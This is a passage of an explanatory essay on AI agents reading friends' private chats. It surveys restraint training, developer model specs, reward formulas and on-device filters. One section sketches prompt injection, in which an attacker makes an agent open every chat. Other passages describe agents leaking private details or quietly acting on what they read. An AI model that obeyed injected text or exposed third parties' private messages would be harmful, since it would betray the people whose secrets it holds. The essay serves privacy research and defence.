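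On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best case, the two raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement. Their models also had an easier choice than Bob's agent would, because an ordinary tool could always do the job, while a labeled chat may be the only place where the agent can find the answer.

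### Reasons to train for restraint

Alice has little other protection on Bob's phone, because the messenger's blocks leave some ways to reach her messages and Bob can turn many of the blocks off. Once the agent has access, the model's own behavior may be all that keeps it from exposing her biopsy result when Bob asks about dinner. Training also changes the model for all its users at once, including those who never open their settings, so it could protect many people whose friends use it.

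Permissions are also too coarse to limit an agent to the messages it needs. Full Disk Access on a Mac, for example, has no setting for "only messages about Saturday". The model has to choose what to open within the access Bob has granted.

An agent may also act on what it reads without repeating it. Suppose Bob's agent has read that Farid and his partner separated. A month later, Bob asks it to send invitations to his birthday party, and it leaves out Farid's former partner. The agent hasn't disclosed Farid's message, but some guests may work out what happened, and Bob may not realize why the name is missing. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang and colleagues measure reading separately partly because sensitive details in an agent's context can affect its later reasoning.

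### Objections and replies

Bob's agent is supposed to work for Bob, who has a right to read his own chats. An agent that refuses to read them would irritate most people, and it could withhold from a blind user what a sighted person sees at a glance.

This objection is good against the first rule but weak against the second. Bob loses nothing if the agent finds the time of the dinner without reading about Alice's biopsy. A good human assistant looking for an invitation in a desk drawer wouldn't read the private letters beside it. If the agent isn't sure it has found everything, it can say which chats it left closed and offer to open them.

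The conflict is harder when someone else's secret would help Bob. Suppose he is buying Dana's car and asks his agent to negotiate. The agent knows from the group chat that Dana has quit her job and may need money quickly. An agent loyal only to Bob would use this to push the price down. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training for that kind of loyalty, in which agents protect the person they represent against an opponent who probes for information to exploit. A developer who also wanted the agent to respect Dana's privacy would have to teach it to bargain hard for Bob without using what she told her friends, which would be simpler if the agent had never opened the chat.

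In practice, an agent often can't tell whether a message is relevant until it has read it. If Bob asks how many people are coming on Saturday, almost any message could matter. Farid's does, because he writes in the same sentence that he has separated and will come alone. An agent that skipped it might count his partner. Even the starting time could be wrong if the agent searched only for "Saturday" and "dinner". If Chen had later written "make it 8, the oven is slow", the search would miss the correction, and Bob would arrive half an hour early.

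Agents can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by starting with the messages most likely to contain the answer and reading further only if the answer looks incomplete. A developer still has to decide how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for less reading, and that should depend on the task. Bob would probably accept a small risk of arriving early, but not of missing a friend's message about a severe allergy.

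Alice also can't check whether Bob's agent left her message unread. Training produces a tendency that the developer measures on test cases, and the next version of the model may not have it. Independent researchers can test a model with tools that record everything it opens, and an operating system could show Bob a log of the chats his agent read, but Alice still wouldn't know what happened to her message on Bob's phone. The makers of a messaging app therefore shouldn't count trained restraint as part of what end-to-end encryption guarantees, however well the model does in tests.

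Restraint may also fail when an attacker takes control of Bob's agent through prompt injection, which is when it matters most. The injected text can tell the agent to open everything, and the training that might resist is in the same model the attacker has fooled. Only limits outside the model are reliable against an attacker who fully controls the agent. Restraint still helps somewhat, because an agent that has read two messages has only those two in its context to give away. To get more, the attacker has to make the agent read more, and each attempt gives a permission check or a monitor a chance to stop it.

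These replies support fairly modest training. The agent would open what the task seems to need in the owner's chats, ask before searching them widely, and leave other people's accounts closed by default. The operating system would enforce labels, so that protecting a sensitive chat didn't depend on the model's judgment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training.

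The constitution distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. Bob is a principal when he uses Claude, but Alice is not, and her messages are "conversational inputs", like documents and search results. Claude should still "exercise good judgment regarding the interests and wellbeing of any non-principals". The constitution's examples are people who deal with Claude directly, such as the other side in a negotiation. Alice never does, but the same reasoning seems to cover her.

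Under one of the constitution's defaults, Claude should never help with clearly illegal acts against users, including privacy violations, even if the business that deploys it says to. This protects Bob from the business because he is the user, but it doesn't protect Alice from him. The constitution also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Those values would apply most clearly if Bob asked Claude to go through Nadia's messages.

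None of these passages separates reading a message from repeating it. Several others do bear on the five rules:

- Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes are very costly, judgment may not be reliable enough, or people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. They also warn that training a narrow rule can have wide effects. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself. A model taught never to open a chat could learn the same lesson.
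- They don't want Claude to check in more than necessary during simple tasks. That counts against asking first every time.
- If Claude declines part of a task, it should be open about this. An agent that left a chat closed should therefore not imply that it had searched everywhere.
- Claude should treat instructions inside documents and messages as information and not as commands. If Alice wrote "AI assistants must not summarize this", Claude should take her wish into account, but it wouldn't have to obey. A label that binds the agent would have to come from Bob, the developer or the operating system.

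The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". This wording fits Bob better than Alice, who isn't interacting with AI. The document's more specific privacy rule is about refusing requests for private information about people, so it limits what the model discloses.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in details for themselves while controlling their real-world side effects. A developer thinking about side effects could easily overlook opening a message, because it usually changes nothing that Bob would notice. Sending Farid's news to the wrong person is a much more obvious side effect.

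### Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a formula or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach models what to share in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. A dissertation that includes the work, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the details.

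To make the training data, the researchers combined a setting, such as healthcare or friendship, with one of three principles (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 turned each combination into short scenarios and then into full examples, which mixed information the task required with information the model should withhold. The final set had only 729 examples: 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best version of each model and 73 for the final test.

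The model had to reason about whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then write its answer. Let *A* be the set of required keywords and *D* the set of restricted ones. For an answer in the correct format, the reward was:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

Suppose Bob asks his agent to tell the babysitter when Saturday's dinner starts. The required keywords are "Saturday" and "7:30". The restricted ones concern Dana's job, Alice's biopsy, Elif's medication and Farid's separation. A message with only the day and time scores 1. A message that also mentions Farid's separation scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An empty message scores 0, so the model can't score well by leaving everything out.

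Training made every model much better at withholding restricted information, and most of them also became better at including what the task required:

| Model | Included everything required | Withheld everything restricted | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
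| Mistral 7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |

The improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark, which has longer material and more tool use. Among Qwen2.5 7B's helpful responses, the share that leaked fell from 52.4% to 45.7% when a prompt asked for the same kind of reasoning, and to 33.9% with training. These are small models, and a third of helpful responses is still a high leak rate. Matching keywords is also a crude test, because an agent that wrote "Alice had good news from the hospital" would avoid the word "biopsy" but reveal almost as much.

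*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the keywords with human judgment. In the study, 599 people compared pairs of agent responses and marked what each response leaked or left out, producing 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs. During training, the model wrote four responses to each task. A second model used the annotations for that task to score the responses against each other from −2 to +2. A response's reward was its average margin over the other three, minus a penalty if it was very short.

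The researchers trained three small models this way and compared the results with training on Lan's reward. These are the figures for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model | Leaked something sensitive | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before this training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, Lan's keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
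| Nemotron, reward based on human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The keyword reward reduced leaks partly by making the model leave out more of what people needed. Using human annotations avoided this increase, but the trained model still did far worse than GPT-5.5, mostly because it omitted so much. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had leaked, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Two annotators judging the same response agreed on whether it leaked only 78.4% of the time, which limits how precisely any model could learn the norm.

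*PrivAct* (2026) trains a whole team of agents by passing the reward for the team's final action back to the agents that contributed to it. It reports 12.32% less leakage at similar helpfulness.

All three methods teach models what to disclose but not what to leave unread. Lan and colleagues gave their models the sensitive details as part of the task. Each scenario in *PrivacyAlign* included 3 to 14 completed tool calls, and the model only had to write the final message or action. Training like this would not penalize an agent for reading every chat on Bob's phone.

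The closest existing work to training agents to leave conversations unread is about their choice of tools. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to avoid needlessly powerful tools. Instructing the model to use the least powerful tool helped more after this training than before.

A developer could extend Lan's reward to cover reading by subtracting a penalty for unnecessary messages. Let *M* be the messages in the chat, *N* the ones the task needs, *O* the ones the agent opens, and λ the weight of the penalty:

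$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{|O \setminus N|}{|M \setminus N|}$$

With λ = 0.5, an agent that opened all ten messages to write to the babysitter would score 0.5 instead of 1, and one that opened only Chen's two would score about 0.94. The weight has to stay moderate because, if λ were above 1, an agent that had to read the whole chat to find the answer would score higher by giving up.

Someone would also have to decide in advance which messages each task needs. *PrivacyPeek* did this for 1,182 test cases, allowing for more than one acceptable way to complete a task, so it is feasible at roughly the scale of Lan's training data. Doing so for real conversations would be harder, since even Bob may not know which messages matter.

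### Filtering messages before the model receives them

A filter removes text before the main model receives it, so it doesn't rely on that model's restraint. AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one language model to select the user data that a task strictly requires. A second model deals with outside parties and has access only to that selection. Kochar and colleagues describe the purpose of AirGapAgent as keeping adversarial third parties away from the rest of the user's data. If a restaurant's booking system tricked the second model into revealing everything it had about Bob's friends, that model could reveal only what the first had passed on.

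MINIM, the system that Yu and colleagues built, works on the accessibility tree. A small program on the user's device gives each element of the screen a sensitivity score *s* and a necessity score *n* for the current task, both from 0 to 10. With the thresholds used in the main tests, it then applies this rule:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{remove} & \text{if } n < 1 \\ \text{mask the sensitive part} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s \ge 5 \\ \text{keep} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s < 5 \end{cases}$$

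When Bob asks about the starting time, Farid's message might score *n* = 0 for necessity and *s* = 8 for sensitivity, so MINIM would remove it. Chen's might score *n* = 10 and *s* = 1, so MINIM would keep it. If Bob asks how many people are coming, Farid's message is both necessary and sensitive, so MINIM would replace the sensitive part with a placeholder. This works only if "coming alone" remains.

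Yu and colleagues tested MINIM on 662 pairs of a task and a page from a shopping site, Reddit or Gmail. It kept 94.9% of the elements that mattered to the task and 99.3% of the necessary buttons and input fields. Sensitive content irrelevant to the task, weighted by its length and sensitivity, fell to 10.1% of what the full page would have exposed. General language models instructed to do the same scoring left 19.4% to 31.2%, so training a specialized filter was worthwhile. However, the researchers had added much of the sensitive text themselves, including passwords and login codes, which are easier to recognize than a friend's bad news.

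*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with asking the user first. A language model on the user's device scans web pages for private information and hides less sensitive items by default. When it finds something highly sensitive, it pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access. The model classified information correctly 75.4% of the time on average, and made no errors on some types, including addresses and health information. In a study with 14 people, PrivWeb reduced perceived privacy risk without making the tasks feel harder. As with any form of asking first, the user decides, even if the information belongs to someone else.

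Some filters look for personal data regardless of the task. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that OpenAI released a tool in April 2026 that masks names, addresses, account numbers and similar details in text before further processing. In a group chat, it could mask Chen's name but leave a description of Alice's biopsy that her friends would recognize.

The published figures measure different things, so they can't rank training against filtering:

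| Method | What it controls | Main result | Main weakness for private chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan's keyword reward | What the agent discloses | Leaks in helpful responses fell from 52.4% to 33.9% (Qwen2.5 7B) | Doesn't limit reading |
| *PrivacyAlign* | What the agent discloses | Leaks fell from 56.1% to 28.6% (Nemotron) | Doesn't limit reading |
| MINIM | What reaches the server | 10.1% of irrelevant sensitive content remained | Tests excluded prompt injection |
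| *PrivWeb* | What the agent receives | 75.4% detection accuracy | Depends on the user's answers |

For encrypted messages, the advantage of a filter on the device is that the server never receives what the filter removes. Training a server-side model can't achieve this once the agent has uploaded the whole chat. But the filter has to read everything to decide what to remove, so only the larger model leaves Alice's message unread. She also has to trust whoever wrote the filter, which on most phones would be Apple or Google.

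Filters and training could make up for some of each other's mistakes. If a filter wrongly let Farid's message through, a well-trained agent could still decline to pass it on to the babysitter. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents Lan's training and PrivacyChecker, a module that developers can add to an existing agent, as complementary approaches. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes testing the training both against filters like AirGapAgent and together with them, measuring how often each withholds something the user needed and how often it lets something private through.
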